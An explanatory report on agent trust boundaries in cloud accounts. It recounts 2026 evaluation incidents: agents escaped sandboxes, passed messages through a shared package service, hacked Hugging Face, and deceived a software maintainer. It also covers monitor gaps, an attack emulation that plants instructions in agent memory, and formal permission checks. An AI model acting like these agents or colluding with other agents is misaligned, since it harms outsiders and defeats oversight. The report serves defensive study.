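Security researchers choose the systems they attack and usually build them. Incidents provide evidence about systems people already relied on, but only when somebody notices the incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents under evaluation had acted on outsiders' real systems. All three were measuring how well models can attack computers and had switched off some of the usual safety filters, so these agents were more dangerous than a typical support agent. But the boundaries around them depended on controls that companies also use in cloud accounts, such as sandboxes, network rules and credentials.

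### OpenAI's isolated agents and the service they shared

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran its agents in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, and intended most of the agents to stay isolated from one another. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, and many used the same credential for it.

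That credential let agents write to the service as well as read from it. On 12 May 2026, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents did this without exploiting a vulnerability. There was therefore no boundary between them. Any agent that could write to the service could send messages to every agent that read from it, and a list of roles would not have shown those connections.

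The agents broke through the boundary between their sandboxes and the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for solutions to the hacking exercises that OpenAI had set them.

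OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July outage do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an evaluation and its message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
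| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of the package service | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator access, and rebuilds the service; evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | OpenAI stops the evaluation and finds the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

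The alert on 27 June came 22 days before the one that ended the evaluation. The responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but treated it as something an evaluation of hacking skill might produce. A company could make the same mistake if it sees one agent calling another and assumes a developer set up the connection.

In early July, OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs. On 8 July, the agents rebuilt the message board by putting messages in folder names, using requests that the service accepted without a sign-in. To test the boundary itself, and not just the path that OpenAI had closed, a tester would have had to check whether one sandbox could leave anything at all where another could find it.

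The messages also influenced what agents did. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could be manipulated because they didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. An attacker who controlled a support agent would exploit the same weakness by writing to a finance agent, although no attacker wrote the messages in this case.

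Hugging Face noticed the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out important security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then tried to use commercial language models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but they refused because the log contained real attack commands. Its staff instead used a model they could run on their own computers. A company that plans to investigate its agents this way should check beforehand that its chosen model will read such a log.

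### Anthropic's test machines and an open connection

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 evaluation runs, staff found six in which a Claude model had got into an outside organisation's real systems. They counted these as three incidents because four of the runs had hit the same target.

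Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But an outside partner had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet. Because this boundary was misconfigured, the models got online without having to break anything. They then used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

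A single attempt to connect from one of the test machines would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic lists checking every internet path before a test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed from April until late July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

The false statement in the prompt may have made things worse. The models repeatedly treated real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks that telling them about the internet connection might have changed how they behaved. Developers often describe an agent's limits in its prompt, for example by saying it has no access to billing data. If nobody has checked the description, it can mislead both the agent and the people who read the prompt.

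In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

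In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, mainly because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. In one experiment, staff reran Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident, from points in its transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

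Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A company investigating one of its own agents should therefore give more weight to the requests the agent sent than to its stated reasons for them.

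### The UK AI Security Institute's unenforced limit

UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, across 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
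| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and no agent escaped its sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that giving agents this access was AISI's standard practice at the time but no longer is. The assumed boundary was the scope of the exercise, which was to attack only the simulated network. No technical control enforced that limit, and the instructions didn't tell the agents to avoid using the internet this way or deceiving people. AISI had expected the models' training to make such instructions unnecessary.

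AISI's researchers later reran the scenario in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Asking an agent whether it would cross a boundary is therefore a poor test of whether it will. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A boundary claim likewise has to hold whether or not a company's agents behave as expected.

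The unsanctioned actions started on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the discovery could have taken longer if the agent had not used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

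One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The sandboxes had kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but any two agents that can post to and read from the same public website can communicate through it. If the support agent and the finance agent in the example cloud account both have unrestricted internet access, they can communicate this way even if the permissions inside the account are perfect.

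UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

### How far these cases apply to ordinary agents

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), an opinion article by a designer of access systems, divides such cases into containment failures, in which an agent defeats a security control, and authority failures, in which it misuses access it already has. Bhushan puts OpenAI's incident in the first group and AISI's in the second, but OpenAI's belongs in both, because the agents built their first message board with a credential OpenAI had given them. Most of the researchers' attacks on AgentCore were also authority failures, which a company would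 miss if it watched only for attempts to break out of a sandbox.

An ordinary business agent is much less likely to behave like this on its own. OpenAI found that the system prompt and software it uses in its products could cut the rate at which a model compromised outside infrastructure by more than 99%. AISI also warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended, though, and that condition could easily occur in a business. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises in its evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. An agent whose billing tool has stopped working faces a milder version of the same situation and may try whatever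 else its role allows.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker taking over one of a company's agents and using it to compromise another in the same cloud account. The incident involving agents in OpenAI's research environment came closest, but nobody was directing those agents to do harm. Such an attack could be hard to confirm in an account that does not log data events.

### Old trust between accounts in the Qubole case

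An attack in October 2026 provides better evidence about malicious outsiders, although it did not target agents. Customers of Qubole, which runs a data-processing platform, had created roles in their own AWS accounts that Qubole's account was trusted to assume. Between 14 and 26 October, somebody assumed those roles using credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, according to *Trusted by Default*, an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026). The attacker collected stored secrets and downloaded files from the customers' storage, sometimes whole buckets.

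Customers relied on the boundary between AWS accounts, which AWS enforced as configured. Each customer had given Qubole a role that allowed access across that boundary. A customer-specific identifier protects such a role against confused-deputy attacks, but it does not stop somebody who has the vendor's credentials and knows the identifiers. Every role-assumption request that Wiz attributed to the attacker included an identifier and succeeded.

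Most of these roles served no current purpose. In most of the environments Wiz observed, the attacker made all of that month's requests from Qubole's account to assume a role. Customers could have deleted those roles without disrupting any work, but an unused role causes no errors, so nobody has a reason to look at it.

Morrow and colleagues show a typical trust policy, which names the vendor's whole account instead of one identity in it. The attacker used two identities. Wiz never saw the first do anything legitimate, so a policy that named only the identity Qubole normally used would have blocked it. That policy would still have allowed the second, which also carried Qubole's normal traffic.

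Sentra, a data-security company, noticed suspicious activity in several of its customers' accounts and recognised it as one campaign, which would have been harder for a single customer to do. AWS's management events recorded the attacker assuming the role and listing the buckets, but only data events or the storage service's own access logs would have recorded the downloads.

The attacker appears to have read whatever each role could reach rather than looking for particular data, so the damage depended on permissions that customers had granted earlier, perhaps years before. An agent's permissions can create the same risk after the agent is retired. Suppose the example company moves its finance agent to a separate account and allows a refund agent in the old account to call it. If the company later retires the refund agent but keeps its role and the permission, anyone who gains control of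 that role can still call the finance agent.

### Why incident counts are unreliable

The available incident counts are an unreliable measure of risk because they include events that affected no one. The OECD, an international organisation that advises governments on policy, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI and labels each event. Its entry *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* covers BeyondTrust's demonstration, in which the researchers copied invented records out of an interpreter in their own account. The monitor labels the event an "AI incident", with an AI-generated explanation that the harm is "realized or highly likely".

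The monitor has a separate label, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so, and it would have fitted better. The monitor labels three of the entry's five articles as incidents and two as hazards, although all five cover the same demonstration, so a count of such labels partly measures how journalists worded their articles. The OECD cautions that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

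Counts also leave out real incidents. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because its staff searched more transcripts, and the fourth incident had happened before the other three. At least two of the victims didn't know about the incidents, so they would not have reported them. An organisation that keeps few logs will report fewer incidents than one that keeps many, even if its agents are less safe.

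AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, though AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Rates also depend on which runs are counted. About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic's first search found a break-in in about one run in 23,500. AISI's figure comes from one difficult exercise with open internet access, and Anthropic's comes from a large collection of different evaluations, so the difference is little evidence of how careful either organisation was. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a company's support agent will misbehave.

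The nature of an incident can also remain unclear for days. On 16 July, Hugging Face described its intruder as an autonomous agent system run by an unknown party and reported the case to the police. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intrusion came from its own evaluation. Until then, a list of incidents would reasonably have recorded it as a malicious attack.

### What surveys reveal about companies' agents

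Most of the available survey figures don't measure how common the dangerous configurations are. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AWS publication, *Reimagine 2026*, which draws on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and took place over nine months.

In the interviews, executives described organisations that still use approval processes designed for six-month projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. A security team in such an organisation would not have a complete list of its agents, so it could not know which boundaries to check. The interviews don't show how common this is, since the executives were not a random sample and AWS sells the services under discussion.

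*Reimagine 2026* also cites a survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners. More than half of the businesses used AI, 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly, and 10% had a data governance strategy. Markovic doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how Strand Partners selected them. A company that uses a chatbot to draft emails could count as using AI in such a survey, and a documented approach might not cover permissions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that act through cloud roles.

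Markovic gives no figures for how many organisations run several agents in one account, let agents share a role, keep a default role or test their boundaries. A questionnaire might not answer these questions reliably, because the starter toolkit created roles that many of its users may never have read. It would be better to scan real accounts, counting the agents, the roles they use and the wildcard permissions in those roles, and checking whether each role dates from before AWS narrowed the default in September 2026. Researchers would still have to ask whether anyone had tested a boundary, because a scan could not easily show that.

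AWS's publication recommends setting an agent's security limits outside the agent, because agents can misread or get around rules built into them. This advice is consistent with the incident reports.

### How the number of boundaries grows

Adding agents makes an account harder to check because each agent might be able to reach every other one. The two directions between a pair count separately, since access from the support agent to the finance agent is different from access the other way. An account with n agents therefore has n(n − 1) directed pairs, and adding one more agent creates another 2n.

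Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being open by mistake, and that the mistakes are independent.

| Agents | Directed pairs | Expected number open by mistake | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 50 | 2,450 | 2.45 | 91% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 9.9 | Over 99.9% |

Going from 10 agents to 50 multiplies the number of agents by five and the number of pairs by about 27. Each pair may also need several boundary claims. With 50 agents, testing that none can invoke another, read its memory or write to it takes 7,350 checks. If somebody deploys another agent without telling the security team, that adds 100 pairs the team doesn't know to check.

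One overly broad permission can open many pairs at once, so real mistakes are not independent. A single agent with a wildcard permission to invoke agents opens n − 1 pairs. If every agent has that permission, all n(n − 1) pairs are open. This was true of any account where every agent used the toolkit's old default role and no other policy blocked the calls.

A shared component can connect all the agents even when no role has a wildcard. Suppose each of 50 agents can read from and write to one message store. Those 100 permissions let text pass from any agent to any other, which makes 2,450 ordered pairs, yet each permission may look harmless in a review. OpenAI's package service connected its agents this way.

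Some agents need to work together, so the company does not have to close every pair. Separate accounts reduce the number of pairs that one mistake can open. If the company splits 50 agents equally among five accounts, each account contains 90 pairs, for a total of 450. The other 2,000 pairs cross an account boundary, where AWS denies access unless policies in both accounts allow it. A wildcard in one agent's role can then directly open at most nine pairs instead of 49, provided the other accounts have not granted that agent access. To keep this advantage, the company has to remove cross-account permissions it no longer needs, which many of Qubole's customers had not done.

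## Checking permissions by mathematical analysis before deployment

AWS uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow a request, so a company that has all its policies can work out what an agent's role will allow before deploying the agent. It can do this with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and can cover every possible request at once.

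### From a policy to a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, the tool AWS built to analyze permissions mathematically. Zelkova turns a policy into a formula with variables for the identity, the action and the resource. The formula is true for exactly the requests the policy grants.

A statement in a policy matches a request if it lists the request's identity, action and resource, and all its conditions hold. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are the deny statements, the formula for the whole policy is:

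(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

The wildcard and scoped memory statements shown earlier make a small example. Both belong to the support agent's role, so p is always the support agent. With the start of each resource name left out, they become:

- Wildcard: a is `CreateEvent`, `ListEvents` or `RetrieveMemoryRecords`, and r begins with `memory/`
- Scoped: a is one of the same three actions, and r is `memory/support_agent_mem-EXAMPLE`

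The company wants to claim that the support agent cannot read or write the finance agent's memory. A request violates this claim if its action a reads or writes memory and its resource r is `memory/finance_agent_mem-EXAMPLE`. The claim is false if at least one request satisfies both this condition and the policy's formula.

Under the wildcard policy, `ListEvents` on the finance agent's store satisfies both conditions, so the claim is false. Under the scoped policy, r would have to equal two different names at once, which is impossible, so the policy allows no violating request.

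Zelkova gives such formulas to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a formula true or prove that there are none. They can handle text patterns, numbers and network addresses as well as "and", "or" and "not". Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. Patterns with many wildcards can make the problem extremely hard in theory, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown", which a company should treat as a failed check.

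### Why sample requests miss things

AWS also has a policy simulator, which evaluates individual requests. It is useful for finding out why AWS refused a particular call, but it can't show that no other requests are allowed. A solver treats the identifier of a memory store as a variable, so it can cover every possible identifier, which are too many for a tester to try one by one.

Suppose a developer limits the support agent to memory stores whose names begin with "s". A simulated request for the finance agent's memory fails, as it should. Six months later somebody adds a salary agent, and the support agent can read its memory. A solver checking whether the support agent's role could read any store other than its own would have found this flaw on the first day.

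Zelkova's users can check a policy by writing an upper bound, a second policy that allows the most access they would accept. The solver then determines whether the upper bound also allows every request that the real policy allows.

Searching policies for suspicious text can fail too. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy appears to accept messages from only one source. However, the condition's `ForAllValues` prefix changes the meaning to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source passes, so anyone can write to the queue. If an agent read its instructions from that queue, anyone could send it instructions.

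### Several policies at once

AWS considers the policies of the role, the resource and the organisation together when it decides whether to allow a request, so analysing them one by one can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a role called Ace, which tries to read a bucket in another account. The bucket's policy names Ace's whole account, and Ace's policy allows the read, so AWS allows it. But a solver that searches the bucket's policy only for Ace will wrongly report that the policy does not allow the request. The Qubole attacker used trust policies that also named a whole account.

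Barnett and colleagues built a tool that evaluates the bucket's policy once for the role and once for the role's account, and accepts either answer. They checked the tool against AWS's real decision software on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, which got two unusual cases wrong, and AWS corrected the documentation.

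The tests covered how policies of different types combine and relied on earlier testing of Zelkova for the details within each policy. A proof about permissions is therefore only as reliable as the model, which AWS has tested against its software but not proved to match it. The software is closed, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Still, the model and the software agreed on 1,500 cases chosen to cover the different combinations, which is better evidence than a customer could get from reading the documentation.

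### What customers can use

The tool Barnett and colleagues describe is an internal AWS service. Customers get IAM Access Analyzer. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the analyzer's engine, which condenses a complicated policy into a short list of statements about who has access to a resource.

AWS says that Access Analyzer reports external, internal and unused access, and lets customers run custom checks. The reports of unused access would help find forgotten roles like those in the Qubole case. One of the custom checks, Check Access Not Granted, tests whether a policy grants access that the customer has ruled out. The example company could run this check on the support agent's role before each release and stop the release if the check fails. It should first confirm that the reports cover the AgentCore resources it uses.

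Cloud customers can also build their own analysis. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system based on Z3, a solver from Microsoft. Stedi, a software company, uses the system to show that its employees' identities cannot access its customers' data.

### The support agent's reach, worked out

A solver can establish what an identity may do directly, but the company has to chain those answers together to find an agent's full reach. The permissions below are from the example account, with two versions of the support agent's role. The wildcard version has the old toolkit role's permissions over memory, agents and interpreters.

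| Identity | What AWS allows it directly |
|---|---|
| Support agent, wildcard role | Look up an order; read the help pages; read and write every agent's memory; invoke every agent; run code in every interpreter |
| Support agent, scoped role | Look up an order; read the help pages; read and write its own memory |
| Finance agent | Read the billing files; read and write its own memory; run code in the interpreter |
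| Code interpreter | Read the billing files |

Assume that no resource policy grants anything more, that none of these identities can assume another's role, and that the agents share no channel outside the table. With the wildcard role, the graph of who can act through whom looks like this:

```text
Support agent --- invoke; write memory ---> Finance agent --- run code ---> Code interpreter
      |                                                                            ^
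      +--------------------------------- run code ---------------------------------+
```

The calculation starts with the support agent and adds every identity that an arrow leads to, which brings in the finance agent and the interpreter. The finance agent's only arrow leads to the interpreter, which is already in the set, and the interpreter has no arrows, so the calculation stops. The result is:

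reach(support) = direct(support) ∪ direct(finance) ∪ direct(interpreter)

All three boundary claims fail. The claims about the finance agent's memory and about invoking the finance agent fail directly, and anyone who read the support agent's role could see why. The claim about the billing files fails only through other identities. The shortest path is:

support agent → code interpreter → billing files

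This path is also the most dangerous, because it doesn't depend on a second model following the attacker's instructions. Four longer paths go through the finance agent, since the attacker can send it text in two ways (invoking it or writing to its memory) and the agent can get the files in two ways (reading them directly or running code).

With the scoped role, the support agent has no arrows, so its reach is just its own permissions, and all three claims hold. A developer who removes only some of the wildcards gets a mixture:

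| Wildcard permission left in the role | Cannot read billing files | Cannot read or write finance memory | Cannot invoke finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code in every interpreter | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Invoke every agent | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Read and write every memory | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Read every memory | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| None | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Any one of the first three permissions is enough to expose the billing files, so removing only two of these permissions leaves the claim about billing files false. The claim holds in the fourth row, but invoice totals may still be exposed if the finance agent has been saving them in its memory.

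An account this small hardly needs a solver. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for checking any AWS policies. Its presenters knew the method well, having built a simplified version of Zelkova. They have a point about ordinary mistakes, since a search for asterisks would have found the toolkit's role. But that search would have missed the message queue's misleading condition, and manual review gets harder as agents are added. Fifty agents required 7,350 checks in the earlier calculation. A computer could run them one after another in about 22 minutes at 182 milliseconds each, the median time for Barnett and colleagues' tool.

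### Cedar policies at the gateway

IAM can decide whether an agent may call a refund service, but it doesn't normally have access to the refund amount. AgentCore has a second layer of policies for this, written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. AWS says AgentCore checks each request that passes through a gateway against these policies before allowing access to a tool. A policy might allow the refund tool only for amounts below $100. The gateway blocks any call that no policy allows, and the agent can't edit the policies because they are outside its program.

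AWS designed its policy language, Cedar, so that solvers could analyse policies written in it, and has released open-source software for analysing them. A company can use this software to see how a proposed change would affect access without making up test cases. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, AWS also uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove Cedar correct. Such a proof does not show that a company has written the right rules in Cedar.

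AWS also limits each policy to 10 KB and all the policies on one resource to 200 KB in total. Decimal values can have only four decimal places, which is enough for a limit in dollars but not for an exchange rate quoted to six places.

A bigger difficulty is that harmful behaviour can consist entirely of calls that are each acceptable. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different one, and of another that places a series of orders, each just small enough to avoid needing approval. A rule that checks each call by itself will allow them all, so AWS has added controls that take earlier calls into account.

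### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for an agent, checks them with automated reasoning and enforces them. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network destination. The company decides which connections to allow and picks the documents that describe how the agent should behave, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A language model drafts rules from these documents.

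Greenlight then looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources that the agent shouldn't be able to reach. It also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. Before accepting a change, the company can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Once a person has approved the rules, either AgentCore's gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, enforces them.

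CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Greenlight covers every possible order of tool calls. An agent with ten tools can make about 11 billion sequences of up to ten calls, but a solver doesn't have to check them one by one. For example, one rule might be that the finance agent must not email anyone outside the company after reading a billing file. This rule depends only on whether the agent has already read a billing file when it sends an email. If no permitted call can break the rule, either before or after the agent reads a billing file, the rule holds for sequences of any length.

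In *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for the service by saying that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37% if mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But Greenlight can stop only mistakes that break a rule. If the finance agent pays the wrong supplier and both suppliers are on the approved list, the payment goes through.

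A proof covers every case in the system that the solver analysed. If somebody later adds a tool or changes a rule, the changed system needs a new proof. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, therefore overstates the benefit when he writes that companies will have to test each rule only once.

### Whether the rules say what the company meant

The solver checks the formal rule, which was translated from procedures the company wrote in English. The computer scientist André Platzer doubts that anyone can know whether such a translation is correct.

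Suppose a company's handbook says that an agent may refund up to $100 without approval. The limit could apply per refund, per order, per customer or per day. Under the first reading, the agent may refund $60 twice for the same parcel. Each reading can be written as a valid formula, and a solver can prove that the agent will obey whichever formula the language model produced. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

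AWS checks the draft policy and then has people review it. AgentCore drafts Cedar policies from English and validates them against a description of the available tools. This catches a rule about a tool that doesn't exist, but not a rule that applies a $100 limit to each refund when the limit was meant for the total. Greenlight's preview of blocked calls is more useful here, because a manager who can't read logic can still notice that a second $60 refund went through. But the manager sees only some examples, so although the company has a proof that the agent obeys the formal rule, it has only ordinary testing to suggest that the rule is the one it wanted.

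Some instructions can't be written as formal rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS article, contrasts a refund limit, which can be, with an instruction to use good judgement when a customer is upset. Bellamkonda also notes that the finance, legal and security departments have to agree on the rules before anyone can formalise them, and that reaching agreement may take longer than the rest of the work.

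### Tools and routes outside the proof

According to Dickson, AWS's documentation states the assumptions behind each kind of result. One assumption is that tools report their actions accurately. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", a rule that allows refunds only to verified customers will let the refund through, and the proof will still be correct. Greenlight also can't determine who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact, and a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. Some checks are inconclusive.

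A more important assumption for trust boundaries is that the agent cannot reach a different gateway. Greenlight does not confirm this, because it checks permissions only for the runtime and gateway that the customer names. In the example account, the company could prove that no sequence of calls through the support agent's gateway reaches the billing files. But if the agent still had its wildcard role, an attacker could bypass the gateway, take the role's credentials and send code straight to the finance agent's interpreter. The attacker could then steal the files even though the proof was valid.

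The company therefore has to narrow the role's permissions first. The reach calculation covers routes that bypass the gateway, and the gateway's rules cover how the agent uses its intended tools.

AWS mostly responds to these objections by acknowledging them openly, which Dickson praises. The CBINEWS article sensibly advises running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, giving every rule a named owner, and keeping a person involved in anything irreversible. Dickson would also treat the conditions in any "verified, provided that …" result as things still to check.

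AWS plans to support systems of several agents but hasn't released this yet. Until it does, a company that wants the support agent to pass refund cases to the finance agent can't rely on Greenlight to analyse the handover. Greenlight has also been public for only a few days. Pogorelec and CBINEWS name companies that plan to use it, including Delta Air Lines and Salesforce, but neither source reports results from a working deployment.

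### What a proof about permissions leaves out

Even a perfect analysis of an account's policies is valid only if the software follows them. It would not have found the package-name flaw in AgentCore's Python kit or the shared file that let one Google chatbot control the others.

Analysing IAM permissions misses much of what crosses a network, because that traffic never becomes a request that IAM allows or denies. Researchers sent data out of AWS's sandbox through DNS lookups, which involved no permission to analyse, so a company that checked only its roles would not find this path. AWS has a different tool for analysing which machines can connect. The reach graph also omits channels such as OpenAI's package service unless somebody knows to add them.

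Finally, even a necessary permission can lead to harm. An attacker who controls the support agent can look up any customer's order, unless per-customer sessions prevent it. The finance agent is harder to protect because its job requires permission to read invoices, and that permission also covers forged ones.

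## Testing a boundary by trying to cross it

A company can test a claimed boundary by trying to read a billing file with the support agent's permissions. AWS has to allow or deny a real request, so the test also covers software flaws, network paths and forgotten policies that a mathematical analysis may have left out. But it covers only the requests somebody thought to send, so it doesn't replace solver-based checks.

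### Mitigant's attack emulation

An attack emulation is a controlled, repeatable run of a known attack against resources set up for the test. Torkura, a co-founder of Mitigant, describes one that the company built from Unit 42's findings about the starter toolkit. Mitigant's tool creates two agents in a customer's account, an attacker and a victim, and gives the attacker the toolkit's wildcard role. It then uses that role in four ways:

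1. It downloads the victim's container image and finds the identifier of the victim's memory store in it.
2. It copies the victim's conversation history and adds a hostile instruction to the store.
3. It looks for a code interpreter with a stronger role and runs code there.
4. It invokes the victim and sends it text of the attacker's choosing.

The whole run takes about four minutes. AgentCore needs most of that time to create the agents, and the attack takes less than a minute. The tool then removes everything it created and leaves the customer's existing agents alone.

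Torkura credits Unit 42 with demonstrating the image and memory steps. Mitigant ran all four, which confirms that AWS also allows the interpreter and invocation steps. In the memory step, one request returned the victim's customer-support conversations, revenue figures and login credentials. This data was presumably invented, since the tool creates the victim.

Mitigant sells the tool, and the article ends with an invitation to sign up. The article gives no results from customers' accounts, so it provides no new evidence of how common the toolkit's role is.

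The emulation also gives the attacking agent its own broad role, so the attack would succeed even in an account where every real agent has a narrow one, unless some other policy blocked it. A successful run therefore gives the example company no information about its support agent. The emulation does test whether the company's organisation-wide policies would contain a badly configured new agent, and whether anyone would notice the attack.

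### What the audit log records

With default settings, hardly anyone would notice the emulated attack. AWS's audit log recorded the management events, such as requests to list the account's agents and memory stores, and it also recorded the image download. It did not record the copying of the memory, the planted instruction, the interpreter session or the call to the victim, because these are data events, which the log excludes by default.

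Customers who turn these on pay extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*, and have to choose the right types. AWS lists agent runtimes and their endpoints separately, and it has two types for code interpreters, `CodeInterpreter` and `CodeInterpreterCustom`. A company that enables only one of the two could fail to log the interpreter it wants to monitor. Logging only certain actions keeps the cost down.

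Even with data events switched on, an attack can be hard to spot among routine activity. Only a small fraction of the events that Mitigant captured belonged to the attack. AWS also redacts the content, so the log recorded that one agent had written to another's memory but not what it had written. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* describes the same redaction for gateways. To find out what an attacker planted, an investigator has to read the memory store. AgentCore can produce separate logs about memory, but AWS says that developers must first add monitoring to the agent's code.

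The routine events matter less if each agent has its own role. Only the finance agent's role should access the finance agent's memory, so the company can set an alert for access by any other role, whatever the request contained. If the two agents share a role, no such alert is possible. Mitigant's tool drafts detection rules after each run, which could save some of the work of writing them.

A tester can also miss data events by looking for them on the audit log's Event history page. AWS notes that they never appear there, even when logging is on, so the tester has to look in the storage location where the company sends its logs.

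### Testing the permissions or testing the model

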